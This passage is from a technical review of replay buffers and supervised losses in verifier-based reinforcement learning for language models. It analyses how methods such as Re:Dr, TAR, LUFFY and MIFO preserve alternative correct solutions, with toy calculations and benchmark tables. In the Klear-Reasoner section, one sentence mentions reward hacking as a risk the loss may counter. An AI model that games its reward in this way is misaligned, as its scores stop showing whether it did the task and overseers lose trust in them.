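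Equal replay stores one example of each solution, so A and B each have a 50% share. It pushes A by 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 and B by 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. The table gives the pushes on A and B at three points in the training run calculated earlier. These figures are original calculations for the toy policy, not results from the papers discussed below.

| A / B / failure | Policy gradient | Loss on current successes | Equal replay |
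|---|---|---|---|
| 30% / 10% / 60% | +0.18, +0.06 | +0.45, +0.15 | +0.20, +0.40 |
| 80% / 10% / 10% | +0.08, +0.01 | +0.09, +0.01 | −0.30, +0.40 |
| 95% / 4% / 1% | +0.01, 0.00 | +0.01, 0.00 | −0.45, +0.46 |

As B becomes rarer, the push on it from equal replay rises towards 0.50, while the pushes from the policy gradient and from the loss on current successes shrink to nearly zero. Once A passes 50%, equal replay also pushes A down.

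The outcome depends on the weight of the supervised loss. If equal replay has weight λ relative to the policy gradient, and P is the policy's accuracy, the ratio of A to B changes at the rate

d/dt log(π(A) / π(B)) = (π(A) − π(B)) × (1 − P − λ)

A's lead grows until the failure rate drops below λ, and then it shrinks. With λ = 0.10, the turning point comes at 90% accuracy. A loss on current successes with weight α gives a different rate:

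d/dt log(π(A) / π(B)) = (π(A) − π(B)) × (1 − P) × (1 + α/P)

This is positive as long as A is ahead and the policy sometimes fails, so A's lead keeps growing whatever the value of α.

A loss on current successes also acts on groups in which every rollout is correct, where the policy gradient is zero. Suppose the policy always gives one of two correct solutions, A 80% of the time and B 20%. About 17% of groups of eight then contain no B, and in those groups the loss pushes B down by 0.20. The other groups together push B up enough to cancel this on average. But the pushes in both directions get smaller as B gets rarer, so a policy that has drifted towards A by chance is slow to drift back.

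### Training on the current batch's successes

In *Klear-Reasoner*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model for mathematics and programming, using a supervised loss on its current correct solutions. They followed VAPO, an earlier RL recipe with a similar loss. They argue that the loss makes better use of correct answers and keeps the model's outputs within a reasonable range.

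Their loss averages over all the correct rollouts in a batch, so a prompt with eight correct rollouts counts eight times as much as a prompt with one. If all answers are equally long, the loss's average gradient is therefore proportional to that of Dr. GRPO. At an average accuracy of 50%, adding the loss with α = 0.1 would have the same average effect as making each Dr. GRPO step 20% larger.

Su, Pan and colleagues compared four values of α to choose one. For each value, they trained from the same checkpoint for 100 steps on mathematics problems. The scores are average accuracies over 32 attempts at each problem in the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions.

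| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 73.51 | 64.62 |
| α = 0 | 78.13 | 68.02 |
| α = 0.05 | 77.81 | 69.48 |
| α = 0.1 | 79.37 | 70.42 |
| α = 0.2 | 78.44 | 69.58 |

The best setting, α = 0.1, scored 1.2 and 2.4 points higher than RL alone on the two competitions. Each competition has only 30 problems, and the gains amount to 12 and 23 more correct answers out of 960. Random sampling alone could give each difference a standard error of up to about two points, and the comparison has no repeated training runs, so it is weak evidence that the loss improves accuracy.

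Su, Pan and colleagues suggest that a larger α makes the model overfit a limited number of correct samples and learn less from its mistakes. Scores drop by less than one point on each test when α rises from 0.1 to 0.2, which is too little to confirm this. They measured neither diversity nor reward hacking, although they believe the loss helps against hacking.

If the supervised loss does improve accuracy, the reason is probably something other than the direction of its average update. For example, GRPO's clipping does not apply to the supervised loss, so it can keep reinforcing a correct answer after the RL loss has stopped.

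### One stored example for every solution

d'Aliberti and colleagues built their replay method around the solution modes that ModeBench's verifier reports. Each training prompt has its own replay buffer, which starts empty. When a rollout reaches a new correct mode, the training program stores that answer, up to a limit of 16 modes per prompt. Later answers in the same mode leave the buffer unchanged.

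Each update combines the fresh rollouts for one prompt with the contents of one buffer, which the program picks by going round all the nonempty buffers in turn. For a buffer with k stored answers e, each |e| tokens long, the loss is

replay loss = −(1/k) × Σ (1/|e|) log π(e | x)

A solution that the model found once therefore counts as much as one it found a thousand times. The stored answers are not part of the reward group, so they do not change the advantages of the fresh rollouts. The method is called Re:Dr when combined with Dr. GRPO and Re:Max when combined with MaxRL.

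This loss rewards both accuracy and balance. If each stored answer stood for its whole mode, the loss would equal

−log(total probability of the stored modes) + log k + imbalance

where the imbalance is the KL divergence between equal shares and the actual ones. For the toy policy at 40% accuracy, the accuracy term is 0.92 and the imbalance 0.14. At 90% accuracy they are 0.11 and 0.46. Early in training, most of the possible reduction in the loss comes from giving more correct answers, and later it comes from spreading them more evenly.

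d'Aliberti and colleagues multiply the replay loss by a surprisingly small weight, 0.10 × 15/256, or about 0.006. This gives a whole buffer one tenth of the weight that Dr. GRPO gives to a single correct rollout among 15 failures. In the toy model, a weight this small would reduce A's lead only after accuracy passed 99.4%.

The optimiser may strengthen the effect. d'Aliberti and colleagues used Adam, which divides each step by a measure of the gradients' recent size. In their Dr. GRPO runs with the smallest model, 86% of graph-colouring groups and 98.5% of Python groups were silent. During a stretch of silent groups in a replay run, the stored answers would supply the only gradient, and Adam would enlarge it. They did not test this explanation, but it would also help explain the large gains in accuracy.

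### Gains in accuracy and diversity

The main experiment tested three models, with 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters, on all five ModeBench tasks. Almost every comparison used five random seeds. The control runs used the same prompts and the same numbers of fresh rollouts and updates, but no gradient from replay. The table shows how much replay added to pass@8 and PCMD, averaged over tasks.

| Model | pass@8, Dr. GRPO | PCMD, Dr. GRPO | pass@8, MaxRL | PCMD, MaxRL |
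|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +0.337 | +0.294 | +0.307 | +0.300 |
| Falcon3-1B | +0.442 | +0.271 | +0.133 | +0.049 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.279 | +0.134 | +0.154 | +0.088 |

Replay improved both measures for every model and under both RL objectives. The larger Qwen model gained less than the smaller one, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

In the paper's main result, Re:Max has a 90% higher pass@8 than Dr. GRPO on the smallest model and 1.9 times as many effective modes. Re:Max differs from Dr. GRPO in both its RL objective, MaxRL, and its use of replay. Switching to MaxRL accounts for about 0.05 of the 0.36 gain in pass@8, while replay accounts for the other 0.31 and nearly all the gain in diversity.

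d'Aliberti and colleagues also compared equal replay with RLEP, a method from 2025 that replays earlier successes without balancing them by mode. In its original form, RLEP draws on a fixed pool of successes. For the smallest model, this pool held an average of only 1.00 to 1.02 modes per eligible prompt, so there was almost no variety to preserve. They therefore also tested a version that adds the model's own successes to the pool during training. The table gives PCMD after training the smallest model.

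| Task | Dr. GRPO | RLEP with a growing pool | Re:Dr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 0.003 | 0.344 | 0.711 |
| Countdown | 0.017 | 0.054 | 0.538 |
| Python | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.111 |
| Algebra | 0.000 | 0.013 | 0.018 |
| Ingredients | 0.000 | 0.254 | 0.484 |

RLEP with a growing pool achieved about 35% of Re:Dr's average gain in diversity. If a pool contains three times as many examples of A as of B, replay by frequency starts with a push of 0.45 on A and 0.15 on B, the same as a loss on current successes. But the examples of B remain in the pool even after the model stops producing B, which may explain why RLEP preserved some diversity. RLEP also reduces the weight of replay as the model solves more of a prompt's rollouts, so comparing it with Re:Dr does not isolate the effect of equal weighting.

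A cleaner test used the Re:Dr procedure throughout and changed only the weights of the stored modes. Equal weights improved diversity compared with frequency-based weights: eight answers from the smallest model contained 0.32 more additional correct modes per prompt (95% interval 0.27 to 0.36). This gain came mainly from graph colouring, Countdown and ingredients. The effect on accuracy is uncertain, because pass@8 differed by 0.01 with a 95% interval from −0.12 to +0.14.

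Replay also helped on harder problems. On graphs with four uncoloured vertices instead of three, Re:Dr raised the smallest model's pass@8 from 0.20 to 0.76 and its PCMD from 0.04 to 0.35. Average gains remained positive at the third difficulty level, but at the second level the algebra models still converged on a single solution under every method.

The additional solutions helped when a task changed. d'Aliberti and colleagues took four correct answers to a problem and withdrew an option, such as one colour or ingredient. Because the number of correct answers is fixed, a more accurate model has no advantage. Replay with Dr. GRPO raised the chance that at least one answer remained valid by 20 percentage points for graphs, by 8 to 10 points for Countdown, Python and ingredients, and by 0.1 points for algebra. Replay with MaxRL usually gave smaller gains, and it lowered that chance by 5 points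 when the researchers withdrew two options from Countdown.

### Larger models and failed runs

d'Aliberti and colleagues extended the comparison to a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on four tasks, with one training run per method and task.

| Task | pass@8, MaxRL | pass@8, Re:Max | PCMD, MaxRL | PCMD, Re:Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 0.631 | 0.805 | 0.001 | 0.138 |
| Graph colouring | 0.396 | 0.818 | 0.055 | 0.353 |
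| Algebra | 0.000 | 0.744 | undefined | 0.017 |
| Ingredients | 0.760 | 0.779 | 0.384 | 0.348 |

Average pass@8 was 0.447 with MaxRL, the control, and 0.787 with Re:Max, but much of this gap comes from one failed MaxRL run. On algebra, MaxRL raised pass@8 from 0.227 to 0.365, but the model then stopped solving the task, and none of its 4,096 final answers was valid. Without algebra, the averages are 0.60 for MaxRL and 0.80 for Re:Max. MaxRL's pass@8 also fell on graph colouring, from about 0.70 to 0.40.

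Replay did not prevent the decline in pass@8 on the ingredients task. The untrained model scored 0.88, higher than either trained model, and the replay run ended with slightly lower diversity than MaxRL alone. On algebra, replay kept the model accurate but preserved almost no variety. These runs suggest that replay can stabilise training as well as preserve alternatives, but single runs are not enough to tell how often this happens.

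Since many of the controls performed poorly, better settings might have achieved some of the same gains without replay. To check this, d'Aliberti and colleagues tuned Dr. GRPO separately for each task on the smallest model, choosing among eight combinations of learning rate, batching and entropy bonus. On graph colouring, the best setting raised pass@8 from 0.33 to 0.43 and PCMD to 0.054. Re:Dr's PCMD was still 0.71 higher on graph colouring and 0.47 higher on ingredients, and its accuracy was better on both tasks. They report this final comparison for only these two tasks.

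The Python controls were especially unstable. Two runs with the same settings ended with pass@8 at 0.172 and 1.000, and all 16 Python runs in the tuning experiment ended near 0.17. An average gain on this task therefore depends heavily on how many control runs get stuck. However, replay also raised average pass@8 by 0.25 and PCMD by 0.14 in the six comparisons where the model could already solve some problems and at least 10% of its groups contained both correct and incorrect answers, so it does more than help stuck runs.

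The effect was much smaller on programming problems written by people. The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter coding model on eight problems from Codeforces, a competition website, for 128 updates. Replay raised the share of correct training rollouts by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 2.1. They did not report diversity or performance on other problems, so the experiment shows that the method can run on less artificial tasks, but not that it preserves alternative solutions there.

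### Replay when all correct answers count as one mode

On ordinary mathematics problems, the verifier compares only the final answer, so an algebraic proof and a geometric proof count as the same mode, and the buffer stores just one of them. Replay can still help a model retain the ability to solve a problem, but it cannot balance different methods.

d'Aliberti and colleagues tested this case on six mathematics benchmarks with 32 attempts per problem. Dr. GRPO lowered pass@32 below the base model's on four of them, and adding replay raised it on all six. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, pass@32 fell from 0.875 to 0.767 after Dr. GRPO and was 0.850 with Re:Dr. On OlympiadBench, which contains olympiad problems, the corresponding figures were 0.628, 0.546 and 0.620. Average accuracy per answer also rose on every benchmark, by between 0.4 and 7.8 percentage points.

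MaxRL had almost the same effect on AMC23 without replay, with a pass@32 of 0.850. Adding replay to MaxRL changed results on four benchmarks by at most 0.033, some up and some down. This fits the calculation for the toy policy, where MaxRL has the same average push as a supervised loss on current successes. When there is only one mode to store, a developer may be able to get the benefit of replay by giving rare successes more weight in the RL loss. The MaxRL comparison used only one seed per method.

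### Replaying only what training has suppressed

Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, use solutions stored before RL. Their method, TAR (Targeted Adaptive Replay), samples 128 answers to each training problem from the base model and discards the incorrect ones. A separate model turns the remaining answers into vectors that represent their meaning, and TAR keeps up to three answers whose vectors are far apart. TAR therefore doesn't need a verifier that can identify modes.

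The researchers demonstrated the problem this method addresses in a small simulation. They used GRPO to train a policy with 8, 16 or 32 rollouts per step, and two groups of correct answers started with either similar or unequal probabilities. In 832 of 900 runs, one group's probability fell so low that the policy would sample it less than once per step on average. Only 2.6% of those runs recovered within the next 200 steps.

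TAR adds a supervised loss on a stored solution only when RL has made that solution less likely than it was under the base model. It compares the two models token by token. If a token's probability was higher under the base model, its weight is

weight = 1 − (current probability / base probability)

A token whose probability falls from 50% to 10% gets a weight of 0.8, and a token that has become more likely gets zero. TAR then multiplies the loss for the whole solution by a similar factor based on the average change in log-probability, so a solution that RL has barely affected adds almost nothing to the replay loss.

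In the toy policy, TAR would raise B's probability only when it falls below its original 10%. A policy that never fails would then give A about 90% of the time and B about 10%. B remains, but its share of the correct answers still drops from the original 25% to 10%. Equal replay would instead move both solutions towards 50%.

Li, Galhotra and Cardie trained two Qwen models on 7,500 mathematics problems and tested them on six benchmarks. They compared TAR with GRPO alone and with GRPO plus an ordinary supervised loss on the same stored solutions. The last column shows the number of distinct equations in eight answers divided by the total number of equations.

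| Model and training | pass@1 | pass@8 | Different equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, before RL | 20.9% | 44.2% | 0.51 |
| 0.5B, GRPO | 24.8% | 45.4% | 0.44 |
| 0.5B, GRPO and supervised loss | 21.7% | 45.3% | 0.46 |
| 0.5B, TAR | 24.9% | 46.9% | 0.48 |
| 1.5B, before RL | 36.7% | 59.9% | 0.48 |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 37.9% | 60.2% | 0.40 |
| 1.5B, GRPO and supervised loss | 37.6% | 59.3% | 0.44 |
| 1.5B, TAR | 41.2% | 61.1% | 0.43 |

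TAR preserved some of the variety that GRPO lost, and it did so without lowering accuracy. Its average gains in pass@8 are less convincing than they look, because they come largely from AMC23, which has only 40 problems but counts as much as each of the other five benchmarks. TAR solved three more AMC23 problems than GRPO with the smaller model and two more with the larger one. Without AMC23, TAR's average advantage in pass@8 shrinks from 1.5 to 0.3 percentage points for the smaller model and from 0.9 to 0.1 for the larger. The larger model keeps more of its gain in pass@1, which falls from 3.3 to 1.9 points. The paper reports no repeated training runs.

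The researchers also checked whether the trained models still assigned a reasonable probability to the base model's correct solutions. They counted a solution as forgotten if its probability had fallen at least tenfold. This is a strict test for long answers, since a 300-token solution counts as forgotten if the probability of each token falls by an average of just 0.8%. Models trained with GRPO forgot many solutions, while those trained with TAR forgot only 0% to 4%, including on test problems that were not in the memory. The ordinary supervised loss prevented forgetting about as well, but it held back learning.

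The gradual gate was important for avoiding this restriction. When the factor for whole solutions was removed or replaced with a simple on–off switch, the 1.5-billion-parameter model stayed very close to the base model. Its answers were more varied than with full TAR, but its pass@1 was lower, at 38.5% without the factor and 39.3% with the switch, compared with 41.2% for full TAR. A constant loss with a smaller weight might have restricted learning less. TAR used a replay weight of 1, while the ungated loss in ModeBench had a weight of about 0.006 and improved accuracy. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to show whether a gate is better than a constant loss with a small weight.

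### What replay can preserve

A replay buffer contains only solutions that the model has found. With the smallest ModeBench model, the average number of stored modes ranged from 1.15 to 6.88 across tasks. On average, the Python problems have far more known solutions than the 16 that a buffer can hold. Replay can also do little for a problem that the model never solves. TAR's memory had no solutions for 20% of the training problems with its smaller model and 13% with its larger one.

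Which solutions a buffer can contain depends on when they are collected. A ModeBench run with eight passes of 16 rollouts draws 128 answers per prompt, as many as TAR, but the later ones come from a policy that may already have narrowed. A solution that the base model produces 2% of the time has a 92% chance of appearing in 128 base-model samples, but only a 28% chance in the first pass of 16.

Collecting all solutions before RL has the opposite weakness. In Zhou and Li's Countdown experiment, the model found over three times as many solutions at step 50 as before training, so a memory built beforehand would have missed most of the solutions that later disappeared. A combined method could start with base-model solutions and add new modes during training, but neither paper tests this.

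Equal replay also needs a rule for telling solutions apart, and its measured benefit depends on that rule. In the Python task, a program may return either of two factors whose product is the given number. When d'Aliberti and colleagues counted the two factors as the same solution, Re:Dr's advantage over Dr. GRPO fell from 0.43 to 0.08 additional modes in eight answers at the second difficulty level, and from 0.42 to zero at the third. With a more neutral prompt, the advantages were still 0.56 and 0.50 when the two factors counted as one solution.

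The difficulty is greater for long reasoning. One stored answer can represent a graph colouring almost completely, but a method of proof can be worded in very many ways, and the loss directly raises the probability of only the stored one. TAR's results on unseen problems suggest that some of the benefit carries over to other solutions. However, because TAR compares answers by vector distance, it may treat answers that differ mainly in wording as distinct and keep several versions of the same method.

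## Supervised losses on outside text and demonstrations

A replay buffer contains only solutions the model has already found, but a supervised loss can also use outside examples, such as ordinary text or demonstrations (worked solutions by people or stronger models). Suppose the toy policy assigns a probability of 0.1% to a third correct solution, C. The policy gradient pushes C's logit up by its probability times the failure rate, about 0.0006. A supervised loss on a demonstration of C, with weight α = 0.1, pushes it up by 0.1 × (1 − 0.001), or about 0.1, over 160 times as much.

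The same loss works against correct solutions that the demonstration leaves out. With P for the policy's accuracy, the combined push on A is

push on A = π(A) × (1 − P − α)

and the formula for B has the same form. A and B gain as long as the policy fails more often than α. After that both lose, and training moves towards C alone. One demonstration per problem can therefore replace a collapse onto the model's favourite solution with a collapse onto the source's. The model also copies the length, phrasing and mistakes of its examples.

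### The pretraining loss in InstructGPT

The idea of adding outside text to RL predates RLVR. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT by training it with PPO against a reward model. This made it worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including questions about a passage (SQuAD and DROP), common-sense completions (HellaSwag) and translation from French. To repair these regressions, they mixed in text from GPT-3's original training data, a variant they called PPO-ptx:

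objective = average of [reward − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))] + γ × average of log π(text)

The first average is over the model's own answers and includes a KL penalty towards π₀, the supervised model that PPO started from. The second is over the pretraining text and is weighted by γ = 27.8. It is a supervised loss with the sign reversed, because PPO maximises this objective.

The added text reduced the regressions on all these tests and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, but the model still trailed GPT-3 on SQuAD, DROP and translation. Strengthening the KL penalty instead greatly reduced the reward and never fully restored performance on SQuAD and DROP. These tests measure whether a model keeps its skills, not whether it can still answer in several different ways.

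*DeepSeekMath* defines GRPO without a pretraining term, and the newer methods below instead use demonstrations for the training problems. None of the comparisons below includes pretraining text, so they don't show whether it would help a model trained against a verifier. It would probably do little for a rare habit such as checking for a backup, because a loss on general text weights each pattern by how often it occurs.

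### Adding demonstrations at a fixed weight

Most studies of demonstrations in RLVR train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same set of about 46,000 mathematics problems. Each problem comes with a solution by DeepSeek-R1 whose final answer passed a checker. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) assembled this dataset in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* and compared several ways of using it. They scored each model by its average accuracy per answer over six mathematics tests.

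Adding the supervised loss to the RL loss gave the worst result, 40.1. RL alone scored 45.5, supervised training alone 44.1, and supervised training followed by RL 48.2. Yan and colleagues also found that the combined loss led to very long answers, which they attributed to rigid imitation of the demonstrations.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRFT*, got the opposite result in a preliminary experiment with the same model. Weighting both losses equally worked better than RL alone and made learning more efficient than supervised training followed by RL. The weighting may explain the disagreement, since *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) describes such mixtures as highly sensitive to the weighting schedule.

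### Placing a demonstration among the rollouts

Yan and colleagues' own method, LUFFY, puts the demonstration into the rollout group. Each group has seven rollouts and one demonstration, which always earns a reward of 1. As in Dr. GRPO, the advantage is the reward minus the group's mean reward, without division by the standard deviation. If all seven rollouts fail, the mean is 0.125, so the demonstration has an advantage of 0.875 and each failed rollout has an advantage of −0.125. LUFFY can therefore learn from a problem that the model never solves. With k correct rollouts, the demonstration's advantage is (7 − k)/8, so the demonstration loses its influence once every rollout is correct.

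The update also needs a correction because another model wrote the demonstration. The standard correction multiplies each token's update by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the source model. LUFFY sets the source model's probability to 1, so the ratio is π, the current policy's probability for the token, and the updates on unlikely tokens become tiny. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, a version with this ratio mostly reinforced demonstrated tokens that were already likely under the policy. Its token entropy fell faster than in ordinary RL, and it lost its early lead in accuracy. LUFFY therefore replaces π with π / (π + 0.1), which strengthens the updates on unlikely tokens.

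LUFFY scored 50.1 on the six mathematics tests, 4.6 points above RL alone and 1.9 above supervised training followed by RL. On three tests of science and general knowledge, it scored 57.8, compared with 57.3 for RL alone and 44.8 for supervised training followed by RL. It also kept token entropy higher than ordinary RL did, though token entropy is an unreliable measure of variety in solutions.

### Weights that depend on uncertainty or success

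CHORD, which Zhang, Xie and colleagues proposed in 2025, trains on the reinforcement learning loss and the supervised loss at once and gradually reduces the weight of the supervised one. One version, CHORD-φ, also multiplies the supervised loss on each demonstrated token by p(1 − p), where p is the model's current probability for that token. This factor is largest when p is 0.5 and close to zero when p is near 0 or 1.

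The table compares how much each method pushes the logit of a demonstrated token. The values are original calculations from the update rules. They leave out the overall weight of the supervised loss and, for demonstrations in the rollout group, the advantage.

| Current probability of the token | 0.1% | 1% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain supervised loss | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Demonstration in the group, multiplied by π | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
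| LUFFY | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| CHORD-φ | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

Only the plain supervised loss gives a large gradient to a token that the model almost never produces. For a token with 1% probability, LUFFY's gradient is about eight times as large as it would be if the loss's gradient were multiplied by the token's probability π, but at 0.1% it is still only a hundredth of the plain loss's.

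Holding back on such tokens can reduce forgetting. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, found that much of the forgetting in ordinary supervised training came from "confident conflicts", tokens where the model gives high probability to one continuation and the example has another, such as "truncated icosahedron" where the model would predict "ball". Leaving out tokens in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy nearly eliminated the forgetting on their tests. A softer version multiplies each token's loss by the model's entropy at that point. A four-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 81.1 on general tests before training, 76.5 after ordinary supervised training and 80.1 after training with the softer version. The two trained models were equally good at mathematics.

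Skipping tokens that conflict with the model's confident predictions preserves old skills, but it can also keep the model from learning what the demonstrations are meant to teach. An agent that confidently answers from memory assigns low probability to the first token of a tool call, so the loss would skip that token.

SRFT sets its loss weights by the entropy of the whole policy. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), SRFT's total loss has four parts: a supervised loss and an RL loss on the demonstrations, an entropy-weighted RL loss on correct rollouts, and an unweighted RL loss on incorrect ones. Fu and colleagues report that SRFT averages 59.1 on five mathematics tests, against 49.4 for their RL baseline and 52.5 for supervised training followed by RL.

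HPT, by Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), applies the supervised loss to the demonstration if all the rollouts for a problem fail, and uses GRPO otherwise. With groups of eight rollouts, a problem that the model solves 10% of the time gets the supervised loss in 43% of its groups, while one that it solves half the time gets it in 0.4%.

Some of these results have been hard to reproduce. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) reports that SRFT's training constantly collapsed when run with the implementation included in HPT's code, though that implementation may be at fault. With only 128 demonstrations, HPT worked better when it applied only the supervised loss to them than when it combined that loss with RL.

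### Alternating between RL and demonstrations

Supervised training can undo what RL has taught. When Fu and colleagues trained on demonstrations after RL, the average score fell from 49.4 to 37.4. In *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) attribute this to supervised training changing the parameters much more than RL did. Many of supervised training's changes were unnecessary, since cancelling a random half of them after training lowered accuracy only from 29.3 to 28.4. Cancelling half of RL's changes lowered it from 35.5 to 29.9.

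Their method, MIFO, alternates between the two kinds of training:

- During a GRPO phase, it collects problems on which the model's success rate is at or below a threshold and stores a verified demonstration for each.
- When the buffer is full, it switches to supervised training on these demonstrations, counting only the tokens at which the model is most uncertain.
- During the supervised phase, it freezes the parameters that RL changed most, and then releases them for the next GRPO phase.

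On five mathematics tests and one general test, MIFO averaged 54.3 with the seven-billion-parameter model, compared with 45.5 for RL alone, 49.3 for supervised training followed by RL, 49.7 for LUFFY and 54.1 for SRFT. MIFO used about 6% as many demonstrations as LUFFY. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, MIFO scored 40.0, compared with 33.0 for RL alone and 33.5 for supervised training followed by RL. Alternating supervised training and RL without MIFO's other two measures scored 34.0, so most of the gain came from limiting what the supervised phases could change.

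### A corrected baseline

The case for these methods depends heavily on how they compare with supervised training followed by RL. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) found that software errors had weakened this baseline. Training programs often split a batch into parts and add up the gradients, but in one widely used library the optimiser received the gradient of only the first part. Another error gave tokens in some parts too much weight. Fixing both errors raised the supervised model's average score on six tests from 48.3 to 54.0. The first error caused most of the shortfall and did not affect the mixed methods, which ran on different software. Early versions of that software did contain the second error, which Limozin and colleagues fixed before re-running LUFFY.

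The table gives average scores on the six mathematics tests that Yan and colleagues used, all for the same seven-billion-parameter model.

| Training | As first reported | Corrected or re-run |
|---|---|---|
| RL alone | 45.5 | |
| Supervised alone | 44.1 | 52.2 |
| Supervised, then RL | 48.2 | 57.0 |
| RL plus a supervised loss | 40.1 | |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 46.3 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | |
| HPT | 52.7 | |

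Supervised training followed by RL now scores 3.8 points above the best mixed method. SRFT's baseline had a different weakness, a learning rate one-tenth of that used in the other studies. SRFT still has the best average on the three tests outside mathematics, 62.5 against 59.9. The comparison omits MIFO because its study used other tests. On MIFO's six tests, the corrected baseline averages 58.9 and MIFO averages 54.3.

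The difference is larger for Llama-3.1-8B, a general model with less mathematical training. Supervised training followed by RL scored 43.7 on five mathematics tests, compared with 21.5 for HPT, the best mixed method. The supervised model solved about 60% of the training problems when RL began. The model trained with LUFFY started near zero, so most of its rollouts received no reward.

These results contradict the claim, repeated in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, that running the two stages separately harms the final model, but they don't show that a supervised loss during RL is useless. Limozin and colleagues re-ran LUFFY only once and took the figures for SRFT and HPT from earlier papers. They also point out that none of these studies started a mixed method from a properly trained supervised model, which might do better still. They compared only accuracy,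 so we don't know which method keeps more ways of solving a problem.

### When supervised training narrows a model before RL

Supervised training can also reduce variety. In the toy policy, with A at 30% and B at 10%, a supervised loss on a demonstration of A pushes A up by 0.70 and B down by 0.10, although B is also correct. The policy gradient would have pushed both up. Chen, Liu and Meng (2026) argue in *SED-SFT* that the cross-entropy loss often causes mode collapse in this way, which leaves RL with less to explore.

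Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, tested how the length of supervised training affects later RL. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems with reasoning written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. They saved five checkpoints, after 1.0 to 5.8 passes over the data, and trained each for 400 steps of GRPO with groups of eight and no KL penalty. The table gives averages over three seeds on 40 test problems.

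| Supervised passes | pass@1 before RL | pass@10 before RL | Highest pass@10 during RL | pass@10 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.151 | 0.663 | 0.806 | 0.597 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.660 | 0.750 | 0.643 |
| 2.9 | 0.159 | 0.655 | 0.671 | 0.594 |
| 3.8 | 0.173 | 0.675 | 0.608 | 0.566 |
| 5.8 | 0.187 | 0.700 | 0.481 | 0.553 |

Developers often start RL from the checkpoint with the highest pass@1. Here that checkpoint, trained for 5.8 passes, did worst. The size of the effect depends on the evaluation, however. The highest pass@10 during RL, computed from 20 answers per problem, differs by 0.325 between the shortest and longest supervised training. The final column, computed from 128 answers per problem, differs by only 0.044.

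Aphale and Liu explain the failure by the loss of differences within groups. If each of g rollouts succeeds with probability p, the expected variance of their Dr. GRPO advantages is

p(1 − p) × (g − 1)/g

which is zero when the model always or never succeeds. By the earlier formula for silent groups, more than half of the groups of a model that usually fails are silent when its success rate is below 8.3% with groups of eight, or 4.2% with groups of 16. In one run from the 5.8-pass checkpoint, pass@1 dropped from 0.085 at step 50 to 0.020 at step 200. At the lower value, the formula predicts that 85% of groups are silent.

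A larger model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, started RL with a pass@1 between 0.351 and 0.413, far above the threshold. After RL, its pass@10 was slightly higher than before, at between 0.841 and 0.884 for all four lengths of supervised training. The contrast fits the explanation, but the two models also differ in size, family and initial skill.

The formula better explains why a failing run struggles to recover than why it starts to fail. The 5.8-pass checkpoint began RL with a pass@1 of 0.187, at which only 19% of groups would be silent. Its accuracy had halved by step 50. Silent groups do not push the model in either direction, so something else must have lowered its accuracy.

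The average success rate is also a rough guide to how many groups are silent. If the model never solved half the problems and solved the rest 37.4% of the time, its average would still be 0.187, but 51% of its groups would be silent. Aphale and Liu calculated the 85% from accuracy on the test problems, which may differ from accuracy on the training problems.

Two attempts to fix the overtrained checkpoint failed, each tested in a single run. A KL penalty with weight 0.01 lowered its highest pass@10 from 0.527 to 0.461. Label smoothing, which trains the model to leave some probability for every token, raised pass@1 before RL to 0.600, but the highest pass@10 during RL was only 0.214. This model began far above the 8.3% threshold and still failed, so neither more randomness nor a high initial success rate is enough for RL to succeed.

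### Proximal supervised fine-tuning

Another response is to limit the supervised training itself. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, apply PPO's clipping to demonstrations. For each demonstrated token, let r be its current probability divided by its probability under a recent copy of the model. Training then maximises

min(r, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε))

where the clip function keeps r within the given range and ε = 0.28. Once a token has become 28% more likely than under the recent copy, the objective gives no further reason to raise it. The copy is updated during training, so the model can still learn unlikely tokens, but more slowly. Going from 1% to 50% takes about 16 updates of the copy if each allows a rise of 28%.

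Over about ten passes through the data, token entropy dropped after each pass with ordinary supervised training but changed smoothly with the clipped version. Zhu and colleagues then trained the models with RL. The column for other tests averages seven tests, including one of instruction following.

| Model and training | Mathematics | Other tests | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 38.0 | 59.9 | 73.9 |
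| Qwen2.5-7B, supervised, then RL | 52.4 | 59.9 | 53.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, clipped, then RL | 53.3 | 64.1 | 73.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 20.1 | 52.7 | 78.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised, then RL | 40.5 | 53.2 | 31.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, clipped, then RL | 41.8 | 62.0 | 71.0 |

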